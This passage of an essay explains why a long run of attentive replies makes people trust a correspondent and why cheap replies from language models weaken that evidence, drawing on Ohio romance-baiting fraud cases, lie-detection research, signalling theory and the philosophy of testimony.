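# Why sustained replies make people trust a correspondent, and what could replace them as evidence

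## What does it mean to trust someone because they keep replying?

People often come to trust a correspondent, the person or program they exchange messages with, because it keeps answering them attentively. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied parts of this habit for decades, mostly in work on conversation and lying. The habit matters more in practice now that language models, AI systems that generate text, can produce relevant replies with very little human effort, when each reply used to take a person some time. People usually take the replies as evidence of several things at once, and whether their trust is sensible depends on what those things are.

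A fraud case from Ohio illustrates the habit. *Ohio Brother and Sister Lose More Than $1M in Cryptocurrency Investment Scam* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio, 2025) describes allegations in a civil complaint. An elderly man in Bristolville answered a text from an unknown sender looking for someone named "Zach", and the two gradually became friendly. The sender suggested moving to the messaging app Telegram, went by "Shaw Goddess" there, and claimed to be a successful investor. On the sender's instructions, the man opened accounts at two cryptocurrency exchanges, wired them more than $1 million, and sent the cryptocurrency he bought to an investment platform that turned out to be fake. Researchers call this romance-baiting, a kind of fraud in which weeks of friendly or romantic messages lead up to a fraudulent investment. The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, also says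 the investment pitch comes "after weeks of communications".

If the first text had recommended the platform outright instead of mentioning Zach, it would have been a mass message, which most people delete. The advice the man eventually followed had no better support than that message would have had, but by then he had received a long run of replies to things he himself had written.

### Contingent replies and interactivity

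A reply is contingent if its content depends on what the other party has just said. A simple test is whether the same reply would have been sent if the other party had written something different. "Thank you for your message" fits almost anything, so it is barely contingent. "Did your sister get home before the snow?" makes sense only as a reply to someone who has mentioned a sister and a journey. Most replies fall between these two.

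Interactivity is the wider notion: how far an exchange is two-way, contingent and prompt, as opposed to a one-way message. Burgoon, Buller and Floyd (2001), in *Does Participation Affect Deception Success?*, distinguish more from less interactive communication by four properties, each of which they put as a question:

- **Contingency:** does what each person says depend on, and respond to, what the other says?
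- **Transformation:** do the parties influence each other, with enough feedback that the exchange develops as it goes?
- **Participation:** does everyone both send and receive, or does one side transmit while the other looks on?
- **Synchronicity:** does the exchange happen in real time or with a delay?

Their paper doesn't rate particular media, though it gives a message left on an answering machine as an example of monologue. The ratings below are one way to answer the questions for familiar formats in typical use.

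| Format | Contingency | Transformation | Participation | Synchronicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Low in a first letter, higher in an answer | Slow, over several letters | One writer at a time; two-way only if the reader writes back | Low: days or weeks |
| Recorded message | None | None | One-way | None |
| Email thread | High | High | Two-way | Low to moderate: minutes to days |
| Live chat | High | High | Two-way | High |

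An email thread and a live chat differ only in the last column, which suggests that speed is separate from attentiveness. The rating also depends on more than the format. Burgoon and colleagues point out that interactivity varies within a format: most television is nearly one-way, but a call-in talk show is much less so. By the same reasoning, a chat window that returns stock answers has more in common with the recorded message than with the chat between friends it resembles.

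*Testing the Interactivity Principle* (Burgoon, Bonito and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes two senses of interactivity: what a medium allows and what its users feel. The structural sense covers properties such as contingency and participation. The experienced sense covers how involved people are, how smoothly the exchange runs, and how far they perceive connection, similarity and understanding. Telegram provided the structure for the man in Ohio, and the growing friendliness was part of the experience. The paper calls interactivity "value-neutral". It may help people work together, and it may equally help a sender appear credible while passing on bad information.

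None of the four properties concerns who or what the other party is. The 2001 paper covers that with two other features: whether the parties are human or humanlike, and whether they know each other or use anonymous or fictitious identities. An exchange can therefore rate highly on all four even if the other party is a program or a person using a false name.

### A person, good intentions, true statements

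People tend to draw three conclusions from a run of good replies: that a person is there, that the person means well, and that the statements are true. They rarely draw them separately, though each can be true when the others are false. Swindlers rely on one conclusion leading to the next, as the same Ohio prosecutors describe in a *Complaint in Forfeiture* (2025) covering a similar group of cases. The fraudster first gains the victim's affection and trust, and only then recommends cryptocurrency.

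A library might run a chat program on its website that identifies itself as a program in its first message and gives the correct opening hours. Its statements are true, but no person is replying, and any goodwill belongs to the librarians who set it up. Goodwill can also exist without true statements or a person replying. For example, a charity might set up a program to help people claim benefits, but the program might give them the wrong income limit.

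According to a complaint, a woman in Mentor, Ohio, lost her life savings, about $663,352, in a swindle after exchanging messages about hobbies and religion with a new "friend" she believed lived in Seattle. A person was quite possibly writing the replies. But the complaint says the criminal groups behind such schemes often force victims of human trafficking to take part, so that person may have wished her no harm. If the writer was coerced, the intentions that matter are those of whoever directed the conversation.

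Even "a person is there" may mean that some human being is writing, that the same human being has been writing all along, or that the writer is who they claim to be. In another set of cases, the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, warned that the correspondents "usually appear to be one individual, but may not be only one individual" (*United States Attorney's Office Files Civil Forfeiture Action to Recover $3.4 Million*, 2026). Replies alone do not settle even whether a human being is writing. In the experiment behind *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), researchers told participants that both of their chat partners were people, when one was a language model.

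Swindlers sometimes profit from telling the truth. One of the victims in the Ohio complaint, a Michigan man, tested the platform by requesting a small withdrawal before committing more money. The implied promise that he could take money out was true for that amount at that time. The withdrawal went through, so he invested more. The complaint describes such early withdrawals as a frequent tactic.

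The Bristolville case also shows that a sincere friend can give false advice. Before the man discovered the fraud, he persuaded his sister to invest, and she put in more than $600,000. She had about as good grounds as anyone could have for the conclusions about presence and goodwill, because her correspondent really was her brother and he had risked his own savings on the same advice.

### Truth bias

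Psychologists have run many experiments on whether people can tell truthful statements from lies. One of the steadiest results is truth bias, the tendency to judge messages true more often than they are. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) is the standard reference. It is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, and covers 206 documents, the earliest from 1941, and 24,483 judges. In a typical study, about 41 judges each assessed 16 messages, each from a different stranger. The typical message lasted 52 seconds, most were audiovisual, and the judges had no special aids or training. In the great majority of samples, exactly half of the messages were lies, so a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time.

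The judges were right 54% of the time. They correctly identified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

At these rates, an average judge who sees 100 truths and 100 lies accepts 61 of the truths and 53 of the lies. The judge therefore calls 114 messages true when only 100 are, and this surplus is the truth bias. A judge's belief is weak evidence that a message is true, because only a little over half of the 114 accepted messages are true. Bond and DePaulo calculated this rate directly from studies with an even split of truths and lies and got 54%.

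The highest average accuracy in any of the 292 samples with percentage scores was 73%, and Bond and DePaulo attribute the occasional high score to chance in small studies. Police officers, judges and others whose work exposes them to lies did no better than other people when both groups assessed the same messages. People do have some ability to detect lies, however. Truths appear more honest than lies, and the gap, relative to the usual spread of judgments, is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists have measured.

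Researchers disagree about why people lean towards belief. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, defends truth-default theory, which holds that people believe what they hear unless something prompts them to doubt it. The psychologist Chris Street argues instead that people make an informed guess. When they have no useful clues about a particular case, they rely on their general knowledge that most people are honest most of the time. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021) compare the two accounts in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* and note that both predict more "true" than "false" verdicts in most situations. They also cite an experiment by Street and colleagues in which people relied more on general knowledge as the specific clues became less useful, as the guessing account predicts.

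The dispute matters in practice because the two views differ on how knowing that scams are common affects belief. If belief is a default, someone deep in a friendly exchange is not weighing the correspondent's claims at all, and this knowledge may never come to mind. If belief is a guess, the same knowledge should lower it directly by changing the best guess. Levine's own early work found that warning people about possible deception reduced truth bias without removing it, which seems compatible with either view.

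### What the 54% figure says about ordinary life

The figure depends on the experimenters' even mix of truths and lies. Bond and DePaulo estimate that accuracy would be roughly 60% where almost nobody lied and 48% where almost everybody did, assuming people were equally suspicious in both settings. If 5 statements in 100 are lies, someone who believes them all is right 95 times, while someone judging at the experiments' hit rates is right about 60 times. Truth bias is therefore reasonable in most of daily life, at least where being fooled occasionally does little damage. It works badly for texts from unknown numbers, where the share of lies may be far higher. Bond and DePaulo observe that liars who can choose their setting should choose the most trusting one.

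The experiments probably make people look more alert than they are, because judges in a laboratory are told to decide whether each message is a lie, and hardly anyone reads a friend's texts that way. Levine gives the example of research assistants who pose as participants in psychology experiments. Real participants almost never suspect them, and Levine puts accuracy at "near zero, not 54%". This is an experimenter's observation and not a measured rate, but it fits the Ohio case well enough, since no one in a chat about a wrong number is asked to rate anyone's honesty.

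The experiments also understate how well people can detect lies, because the judges must decide on the spot and cannot check anything. Sánchez and colleagues report that across four studies of lies people had caught in real life, 82% of the giveaways were things such as physical evidence, information from third parties or a confession, and only 17% were the liar's behaviour, although one later study did not find this pattern. These studies cover only lies that were discovered, so they cannot show what share of lies people catch. Outside information also helped in eight experiments, where accuracy was 57% for judges who saw only the sender's behaviour and 75% for those who also had information about the context.

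The fraud victims who worked out what was happening did so from problems with withdrawals, taxes or the website, not from the replies themselves. The Bristolville man could not withdraw his money, and the platform then demanded that his sister pay a 10% tax in advance, which contradicted what he knew about taxation. The Michigan man stopped paying when the platform could not explain how an overseas company would pass his taxes to the US authorities. He lost about $12,000, far less than the other victims the complaint describes in detail. A Californian looked into the website and learned that it had been one day old when he sent his money, but by then the money was gone.

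The meta-analysis excluded studies in which sender and judge already knew each other, and its typical message lasted under a minute, so the 54% figure is not an estimate for people who have exchanged messages for weeks. Bond and DePaulo did find, however, that people rate someone they are talking with as more truthful than onlookers do. The experiments also tested whether people could detect lies, so a sender who sincerely believed something untrue would have counted as truthful. The sister in Ohio could have detected every lie and still lost her money, because her brother was not lying to her.

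## Why did a reply ever count as evidence?

There used to be two good reasons to give weight to a long run of relevant replies. Such replies were hard to fake, which was mainly evidence that a person was sending them. A person who replies is also answerable, because the other party can ask how they know something and complain to them if it turns out to be wrong. This is mainly evidence that what the person says is true. Neither reason is nearly as good evidence that the person means well.

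### Costly signals

People cannot observe a correspondent's intentions, so they infer them from cues, which are features they can observe. Many cues are easy to fake. A costly signal is a cue that is informative because producing it takes an impostor more effort or money than it is worth.

The economist Michael Spence applied this idea to hiring in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be, but they can see whether the applicant has a degree. According to *Signaling and Screening* (2009), LSE lecture notes that cover the paper, the signal works if its cost is "negatively correlated with productivity", so that better workers pay less for it. Suppose a degree adds $200,000 to a person's lifetime earnings. If it costs a capable student $100,000 in fees and effort and a weaker student $300,000, only the capable student gains by taking it,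 and employers can rely on the degree even if the course teaches nothing useful. If it cost both students $100,000, both would take it and employers would learn nothing. A high cost is therefore not enough unless it is higher for the people employers want to screen out.

Replies had roughly this property. A friend who enjoys the conversation gives up very little by answering, but an impostor has to work at every answer.

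The biologists Amotz Zahavi and Alan Grafen explained some extravagant animal displays in a similar way. Marsili (2025), in *How online misinformation works*, gives the example of the peacock's tail. A huge tail uses up energy and makes the bird more vulnerable to predators, so only a fit peacock can support one. Marsili contrasts the tail with signals that stay honest because cheats are punished. Some male sparrows have plumage badges that show dominance, which lets the birds settle disputes without fighting. When other sparrows find that a badge is misleading, they harass, fight or exclude its owner.

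A reply counted as evidence for two reasons. Writing a relevant one took effort, which made it hard to fake. People caught lying could also expect trouble afterwards, so being answerable for what they wrote gave them a reason to be honest.

*Signals in Social Supernets* (Donath, 2007) applies signalling theory to social network sites. It distinguishes assessment signals from conventional signals. A sender can produce an assessment signal only by having the quality in question, as lifting a 500-pound weight requires strength. A conventional signal has meaning only by custom, like the age on an online profile, where typing 24 is as easy as typing 62. In the Bristolville fraud, the name "Shaw Goddess" and the claim to be a successful investor were conventional signals. A contingent reply was closer to an assessment signal, at least while no program could write one reliably, because answering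 a remark about someone's sister required understanding it.

Donath, following Zahavi, notes that a costly signal is reliable only in the domain of its cost. An expensive car shows that its owner is wealthy, but not that the owner is attractive. The same limit applies to time spent on messages. Donath observes that returning to a friend's page every day to say hello can show how much the relationship matters to the visitor, or only that the visitor has time to spare. An unemployed acquaintance may write for hours a day while a close but busy friend seldom writes.

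Because each reply took a person time to write, months of messages showed that somebody had put in that time and presumably wanted something from the exchange. That person could be a friend who wanted company or a swindler who wanted money, and either might consider the time well spent. The replies were therefore good evidence that a person was there, weaker evidence that the person meant well, and almost no evidence that the person's statements were true.

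### What 30 replies are worth

The strength of this evidence depends on how often impostors can produce it too. The likelihood ratio measures that strength by dividing the probability of the evidence if a claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that a correspondent is genuine, meaning a real person who is who they say they are and has no hidden aim. Anyone or anything else is an impostor. Suppose that a genuine correspondent sustains 30 relevant replies 90% of the time and an impostor 1% of the time. (All figures in this example are illustrative.) The likelihood ratio is then 90 ÷ 1, or 90.

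The ratio multiplies the starting odds. Someone who initially thinks a correspondent is equally likely to be genuine or an impostor starts with odds of 1 to 1. After 30 relevant replies, the odds that the correspondent is genuine are 90 to 1, a probability of 90/91, or about 99%.

Now suppose impostors also sustain 30 replies 90% of the time. The ratio is then 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. The replies may be as relevant and friendly as before, but they no longer help tell a genuine correspondent from an impostor.

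The likelihood ratio can even fall below 1, because busy friends sometimes forget to answer and a program doesn't have to. If 99% of impostors sent all 30 replies but only 90% of genuine correspondents did, the ratio would be about 0.91, and answering every message would count slightly against a correspondent.

The original 1% combines two obstacles. Older programs mostly could not write 30 relevant replies in a row, so the replies were evidence that a person was writing. Human swindlers could always write them, but usually had more profitable uses for their time. Any evidence the replies gave about a person's intentions depended on this second obstacle.

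### When faking replies pays

An impostor who is after money gains by keeping up a conversation only if

number of replies × cost per reply < chance of success × gain.

Suppose a scheme takes 300 replies and has a 1% chance of bringing in $10,000, so each attempt is worth $100 on average. If each reply costs $0.50 in labour, the conversation costs $150 and the impostor loses money. At $0.001 per reply, it costs $0.30 and the scheme is easily profitable.

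The condition also shows how limited the old protection was. A 1% chance of the Bristolville man's $1 million is worth $10,000, more than 60 times the $150 cost of 300 replies at 50 cents each. Criminal groups can also lower labour costs, for instance by coercing people to write. And the $150 cost applies only if a target receives all 300 replies. If nine targets in ten drop out after 20, the average conversation takes 48 replies and costs $24, so even the $10,000 scheme pays with every message written by hand. A scammer who pays for labour therefore wants unpromising targets to leave early.

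*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) applies this reasoning to scam emails. On a website that catalogues them, 51% of the messages named Nigeria as the source of the promised money and another 34% named some other West African country. Many people associate Nigeria with exactly this fraud, so mentioning it seems a poor way to get replies. Herley argues that the scammer does not want replies from most people. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but following up each response takes a lot of work, which is wasted if the person grows suspicious halfway through. An outlandish story puts off such people at the start, and the few who still reply are the most likely to pay.

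Herley's model has three quantities. Let d be the share of people who would pay if the scammer pursued them, G the net profit from each of those people, and C the cost of pursuing someone who never pays. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if

d > C / (G + C).

If 1% of people would pay, pursuing everybody is profitable only when the profit from a success is more than 99 times the cost of a failure. Otherwise the scammer has to choose targets, and will miss many people who would have paid because the choices are imperfect. In one of Herley's examples, the profit from a success is nine times the cost of a failure, and the scammer can pick the likelier victim out of a pair 90% of the time. If one person in ten is a potential victim, the most profitable strategy reaches 82% of the potential victims. If one in a hundred is, it reaches only 34%. The number of actual victims therefore falls about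 24-fold when the number of potential victims falls tenfold. Costly correspondence protected many people who would have believed the story, because looking for them would have cost scammers more than it earned.

This is the same condition as the one for 300 replies, since G + C is what a successful scammer takes in before costs. If a successful scam takes in $10,000 and each person costs $150 to pursue, pursuing everybody pays if more than 1.5% of people would fall for the scheme. At 30 cents per person, it pays if more than 3 people in 100,000 would.

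Herley only briefly considers the case where C is zero, using spam as the example, and remarks that there is then "little point in restraint". The rest of the paper assumes a positive cost, which was sensible when people had to write the follow-up messages. If a program writes them, a scammer has less reason to open with an absurd story and can spend weeks on sceptics as well. People who recognised scams by their absurdity would lose that warning. Scammers would still have other costs, such as the work Herley mentions of recruiting people to move stolen money, but they bear much of that cost only after a success.

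Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* argues that the main weakness of Herley's account is its lack of data on success rates. Perhaps beginners send most of the "Nigerian" emails because the format is familiar and cheap, and mostly fail, while a smaller number of more plausible emails earn more. This is a fair objection to Herley's explanation of the wording, but it does not affect the arithmetic, because each follow-up uses up a scammer's resources and has to be rationed whatever the first email says.

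When replies become easier to produce, the starting odds also change. Schemes that used to lose money become profitable, and each impostor can run more conversations at once, so impostors make up a larger share of the strangers who write to people. The table combines this effect with the change in the likelihood ratio, again using illustrative figures. Each cell gives the probability that a correspondent is genuine after 30 relevant replies, assuming genuine correspondents sustain them 90% of the time.

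| Share of correspondents who are genuine at the start | Impostors succeed 1% of the time (ratio 90) | Impostors succeed 45% of the time (ratio 2) | Impostors succeed 90% of the time (ratio 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 67% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 18% | 10% |

As long as replies are hard to fake, even a large rise in the share of impostors does limited damage, because 30 replies still bring the probability that a correspondent is genuine back up to 91%. Once impostors can reply as well as anyone, that probability depends only on the starting share of impostors.

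### Being answerable for what one says

Even if the likelihood ratio has fallen to 1, a correspondent who replies can still answer for what they say. Philosophers study this as part of testimony, their term for learning things by being told them. They disagree about whether a speaker's word is simply one more piece of evidence. Moran (2005) defends the assurance view, which holds that it is not. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, he argues that a speaker who tells someone something explicitly takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives the listener a different kind of reason for belief from ordinary evidence.

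Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes telling as an invitation to trust. Suppose a man looks as if he needs to know the time, and a woman tells him it is noon. If he treats this as no reason at all to think it is noon, he slights her. If he overhears her saying it to someone else, he can disregard it without slighting her. The difference, according to Hinchman, is that she invites his trust only in the first case.

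The invitation also puts a burden on the speaker. The listener gains a right to ask for reasons, and can accuse the speaker of misleading them if there are none. People sometimes try to avoid this burden. In another of Hinchman's examples, Stephen and Anna are returning from a visit to her parents, and he wants her to realise that she was cruel to her mother. If he tells her so, they will quarrel. So he says, as if to himself, that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel, and leaves her to draw the conclusion. Anna may come to believe it, but she cannot demand that he justify the accusation, because he never addressed it to her.

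In *Assurance views of testimony*, Nickel describes a related practice called passing the buck. If Frost tells a friend that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library and a third person doubts it, the friend does not have to search the catalogue. The friend can answer that Frost said so, and Frost is then responsible for justifying the claim.

These examples involve single remarks, but the right to ask for reasons is easier to use in a correspondence than when reading a leaflet, because the reader can ask in the next message. Nickel also explains how answerability could make statements more reliable. Speakers know that listeners may hold them to account, so they try to say only what they can justify. Listeners who realize this have a further reason to believe what they hear.

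Replies can also help a speaker give an assurance that suits the listener. In Nickel's example, Serena assures Henrik that the leftovers in the refrigerator are still edible. Her private opinion might be of little use to him if his standards are stricter than hers, perhaps because he has recently had food poisoning. If she takes this into account, her assurance is more useful to him than her opinion alone. In an exchange of messages, Henrik can tell her about the food poisoning before she answers, whereas the advice in a food safety leaflet is fixed.

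### The evidentialist objection

Philosophers who think that a speaker's word supports a belief only as evidence object that taking responsibility for a statement does not make it true, and that liars give assurances as readily as anyone else. Nickel gives the example of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and dean. In 2011, much of his research turned out to rest on fraudulent data. Colleagues and doctoral students had believed him without making checks that would have exposed the fraud. They had respectable grounds, since he was highly trained, published in journals that vetted the work, and had a reputation to protect. Nickel concludes that, where standards are high, reasonable trust requires substantial independent checks.

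*The Epistemology of Testimonial Trust* sets out the objection as a dilemma. If an assurance gives a reason for belief even when the speaker is unreliable, trust seems to create reasons out of nothing. If it gives a reason only when the speaker is reliable, the reliability seems to provide the whole reason and the trust is redundant.

Hinchman holds that trusting a speaker gives no support to a belief if the speaker is untrustworthy on the subject, or if there is good evidence of untrustworthiness that the listener ought to have. But the listener does not need to gather evidence of trustworthiness first. Hinchman compares this with memory. Someone who remembers eating cereal for breakfast can reasonably believe it without first establishing that their memory is reliable, as long as it is. In the same way, trust lets the listener rely on a trustworthy speaker without reasoning from the speaker's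 record.

Faulkner (2021) offers another reply to the objection in *The Presumption of Assurance*, arguing that a listener's reason for belief comes from trusting what the speaker tells them, and that certain background presumptions, if true, connect the listener's justification with the truth. *The Epistemology of Testimonial Trust* also replies, rejecting both halves of the dilemma by separating the reasons that guide reasonable belief from other kinds of epistemic reason. In support of the assurance view, Moran and the philosopher Benjamin McMyler also argue that a listener can gain a right to complain to the speaker if a statement proves false, and that an account based purely on evidence cannot explain this right (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*).

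The argument about complaints seems to describe well what people owe one another, but a right to complain about a false statement does not make it less likely to be false. So the objection is largely correct for someone deciding whether to send money. Even on Hinchman's account, the Bristolville man's trust gave him no good grounds for belief, because the sender was not trustworthy, and the friendly messages need not have revealed this. The account does help explain why doubting the sender would have been awkward. If refusing to take a friend's word is a slight, checking feels ruder as a correspondent becomes friendlier.

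### Vigilance and what a liar can lose

Answerability can make statements more reliable only if listeners catch at least some falsehoods and speakers suffer for them. *Epistemic vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) claims that humans have a set of cognitive mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. It argues that the main danger lies in other people's interests and honesty rather than their competence, because people benefit from misleading others in many situations. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian questioned parts of this account, and Sperber replied in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (2013) that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of listeners' vigilance.

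Vigilance, as Marsili describes it, includes judging whether a claim is plausible and whether its source deserves trust, and it works over the long term and across a whole community. When one person finds out about a lie and tells others, the liar's reputation suffers even with people who never heard the lie. This fits Sánchez and colleagues' figures on how everyday lies come to light, in which the liar's behaviour gave away only a few of them. In experiments, people told truths from lies only 54% of the time, but a community can punish a fair number of lies even if its members are poor at detecting them as they hear them.

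Reputation can also keep people honest with listeners they do not care about. A car dealer who is indifferent to a customer may still describe a car accurately, because the customer knows where to find the dealer and may talk to the neighbours. A speaker's answerability is therefore evidence that a statement is true, but it does not show that the speaker means well.

A reply works as evidence only if there is someone to hold responsible later. Marsili lists anonymous and unaccountable sources among the features of online communication that change the incentives to be truthful. Donath similarly argues that a person met among friends or colleagues is tied to the identity they have in that group, while a person met in isolation can make claims that are hard to verify. Warranting theory, a branch of communication research, deals with how much weight to give information that a person cannot easily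 manipulate. The Bristolville man could challenge "Shaw Goddess" and get answers for as long as the conversation lasted, but he had very little hold on the sender after that, because someone using a false name on Telegram can abandon the account when the lies come out.

Someone can be answerable for replies that no human wrote. If a library's chat program gives the wrong opening hours, a visitor can complain to the library, which has a name, an address and a reputation in the town. A program that a stranger runs under a false name may give equally good reasons for what it says when challenged, but if those reasons prove false, the user will have nobody to complain to.

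## Is a liar more believable in conversation than in a speech?

*Interpersonal Deception Theory* (Buller and Burgoon, 1996) predicts that conversation helps a liar on balance, even though the listener can ask awkward questions. Experiments support part of this. People tend to believe someone they are talking with more than onlookers do, but there is only weak evidence that they are worse than onlookers at telling that person's lies from truths.

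### How conversation could help a liar

Suppose an employee forgot a deadline and wants his manager to think his computer broke down. He can leave the excuse as a voicemail or tell her in person. According to the theory, he should talk to her, for four reasons.

Conversation creates rapport. Two people who take turns speaking fall into a shared rhythm, nod at each other's remarks and begin to feel connected, which makes them judge each other more leniently. The rhythm also makes the employee's task easier, because a familiar pattern of talk takes less thought and helps him seem relaxed.

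He also gets feedback from the manager. If she frowns, he knows that she has doubts, which he could not learn by leaving a voicemail. Listeners seem to be bad at hiding such doubts. In *Interpersonal Deception* (1995), Burgoon, Buller and colleagues paired people for interviews in which one of them lied or told the truth, and made some interviewers suspicious beforehand. The interviewees noticed the suspicion.

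Feedback lets a liar repair a weak answer. If his story seems unconvincing, he can add an error message or the name of a repair shop. The manager may even supply a detail by asking whether the latest update caused the problem, and then the liar only has to agree. Buller and Burgoon expect signs of strain to show early in a lie and fade as the liar adjusts.

Finally, in conversation the manager has to follow what he says, plan her reply and stay polite, which leaves less attention for checking whether the story makes sense. Burgoon, Buller and colleagues (1996), in *Deceptive realities*, add that people normally cooperate in conversation and assume the other person is trying to be truthful and relevant, because they could hardly follow the talk otherwise.

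Conversation also has disadvantages for the liar, who must invent answers on the spot while keeping up his side of the exchange, and may stumble at first. The theory allows for these disadvantages and predicts only that the advantages outweigh them.

The theory includes a broader claim, called the interactivity principle, that the degree of interactivity in an exchange systematically changes how people communicate and what results from it. Interactivity has several components, so researchers have to test them separately. Most tests concern participation, meaning whether both sides speak or only one does.

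### Dialogue and monologue

A 2001 experiment by Burgoon and colleagues compared lies told in dialogue and in monologue. Students came to the laboratory in same-sex pairs. Half the pairs had been friends for at least six months, and half were strangers. One person in each pair, the sender, answered questions on cards from a game meant to encourage openness. After a warm-up, the questions were about the most significant person in the sender's life, a recent mistake, the most unpleasant job the sender had ever had to do, and responsibility.

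Senders knew from the colour of a small number on each card whether to answer truthfully or to give something short of "the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth". For the deceptive answers, they could lie outright, be vague or leave things out. Half of the senders gave two truthful answers and then two deceptive ones, and the others did the reverse. Their partners did not know about these instructions.

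In the dialogue condition, the pair discussed each topic freely. In the monologue condition, the sender went through all the topics while the partner listened silently. Because the monologue was a speech to one person in the same room, the two conditions differed less than a conversation and a leaflet do. Afterwards, both people watched a video of one truthful and one deceptive answer and rated them. Senders followed their instructions, rating their own truthfulness at 9.62 out of 10 when told to be honest and 2.35 when told to deceive.

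The paper reports 64 participants, which would make 32 pairs, but its results fit 64 pairs. It lists 32 senders in each format, and several of its tests have 60 error degrees of freedom, a number that could not exceed 31 if there were only 32 independent pairs. Most likely, the 64 are the students whom the researchers first recruited, and the count leaves out the friends and strangers who joined them. That would make 64 pairs, or 128 people.

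The clearest result is about the content and delivery of the answers. The ratings in the table run from 1 to 7 and combine qualities such as clarity, directness and smooth speech.

| Who rated the answers | Dialogue, truthful | Dialogue, deceptive | Monologue, truthful | Monologue, deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner | 5.27 | 5.26 | 5.03 | 4.57 |
| The sender | 5.14 | 4.35 | 4.75 | 3.91 |

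Partners in a dialogue thought the deceptive answers were as good as the truthful ones, while partners who only listened rated the deceptive answers almost half a point lower. The senders rated their own deceptive answers about 0.8 points worse than their truthful ones in both formats, but their partners in dialogue did not notice the difference.

The statistical support for this contrast is weak. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the format had no effect, was .049, just under the conventional threshold of .05. The ratings also measure how well an answer came across, not whether the partner believed it.

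Friends reported more rapport, similarity and trust after dialogue (5.14) than after monologue (4.68). Strangers did too on the earlier of the two topics they rated (4.41 against 4.14), but not on the later one (4.42 against 4.51). The result for strangers matters for fraud because fraud usually begins between strangers, but a session of about an hour cannot show how rapport changes over several weeks.

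### Did the partners detect fewer lies?

Burgoon and colleagues write in their abstract that dialogue resulted in "less accurate deception detection", but their evidence is weaker than that wording suggests. They had the sender and the partner each rate how truthful every answer was, from 0 to 10, and counted the difference between the two ratings as the error. The two tests of whether the format affected these errors gave p-values of .077 and .093, both above the usual .05 threshold.

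Whether the answer was a lie mattered far more. The paper reports average errors of about 5 points when partners judged deceptive answers and about 2 points when they judged truthful ones. This is consistent with people believing most of what they hear, whether or not they can reply. Friends were no better than strangers at detecting lies.

The lies themselves may also have differed between the formats. Senders' truthfulness scores for honest and deceptive answers differed by 7.65 points in monologue and 6.05 in dialogue. The smaller gap in dialogue could be chance (p = .12), but if it is real, liars stayed closer to the truth in conversation.

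Milder lies would complicate both of the main results. Suppose a partner rates every answer 8 for truthfulness. If the sender rates a lie 2, the partner's error is 6. If the sender tells a milder lie and rates it 4, the error falls to 4, and the partner looks more accurate without having noticed anything. Milder lies could therefore have hidden some of the harm conversation does to lie detection. They could also explain part of the 5.26 rating, since a mostly true answer is easier to give clearly and fluently. Burgoon and colleagues suggest that a cleaner test would control how much senders lie, for instance by using actors who work for the experimenter.

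### Partners and onlookers

Another way to test the theory is to compare people who take part in a conversation with people who only watch it. Buller, Strzyzewski and Hunsaker (1991), in *Interpersonal deception*, showed each of 50 observers two videotaped interviews in which the interviewee either lied or told the truth. The interviewers believed the interviewees more than the observers did and were less accurate. Observers who knew nothing about the deception relied on better behavioural clues than the interviewers. Once the researchers told them that some people might be lying, they turned to misleading clues in the voice.

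Dunbar, Ramirez and Burgoon (2003), in *The Effects of Participation on the Ability to Judge Deceit*, similarly found that people who took part in the conversation judged the sender more favourably than observers did and detected deception less accurately. Their paper appears to draw on the same experiment as the 2001 study, so the two should not count as independent confirmations.

In Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of lie detection studies, people who were talking with the sender judged about 65% of messages to be true, while onlookers who watched the sender talk to somebody else judged about 56% to be true. Only 13 samples involved judges who were talking with the sender, and the gap shrank from about 10 percentage points to about 5 after Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies, such as the medium and the sender's motivation. Five studies that compared the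 two situations directly also found that conversation partners were more believing than onlookers, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

The results for accuracy are mixed. In comparisons between separate studies, onlookers did slightly better, judging correctly 54% of the time against 52% for partners. In 11 studies that varied the situation directly, partners were slightly better at distinguishing lies from truths, with an average score of 0.286 standard deviations against 0.209 for onlookers, but the difference was not significant. These direct comparisons are better evidence, because other differences between separate studies can easily create a gap of two points.

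Bond and DePaulo think people are reluctant to call a conversation partner a liar, since the accusation condemns the person as well as the statement. This would explain why people believe a conversation partner more, even if they are no worse at detecting lies. The manager in the earlier example might notice everything an onlooker would and still give the employee the benefit of the doubt.

### Truth-default theory

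Timothy Levine, who has studied deception for more than 30 years, offers a different account of why lies succeed. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine argues that listeners believe what they are told until a "trigger" makes them suspicious. The demand for a 10% tax that puzzled the Bristolville man's sister could have been such a trigger.

Levine at first attributed this tendency to lazy thinking but now regards it as useful, partly because communication could not work if people had to verify every remark.

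The theory also offers an explanation for the 54% figure. Levine argues in *Deception and Deception Detection* that some people come across as honest and others do not, mostly regardless of whether they are telling the truth. Most people lie fairly well, but a few are so bad at it that they usually give themselves away, which raises average detection accuracy a little above chance.

Conversation might help liars by keeping the listener too busy to notice clues, but only if those clues would have been useful. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) attributes poor lie detection mainly to the weakness of behavioural clues rather than to judges' misuse of them. It concludes that making liars and truth tellers behave more differently would improve detection more readily than teaching people which clues to look for. An onlooker with nothing else to do may therefore gain very little from paying closer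 attention.

### The base-rate model

Levine and the communication researcher Hee Sun Park developed a simple model of accuracy from the same idea. It starts from the fact that people who lean towards belief do better on truths than on lies. Overall accuracy then depends on the base rate, the share of messages that are honest:

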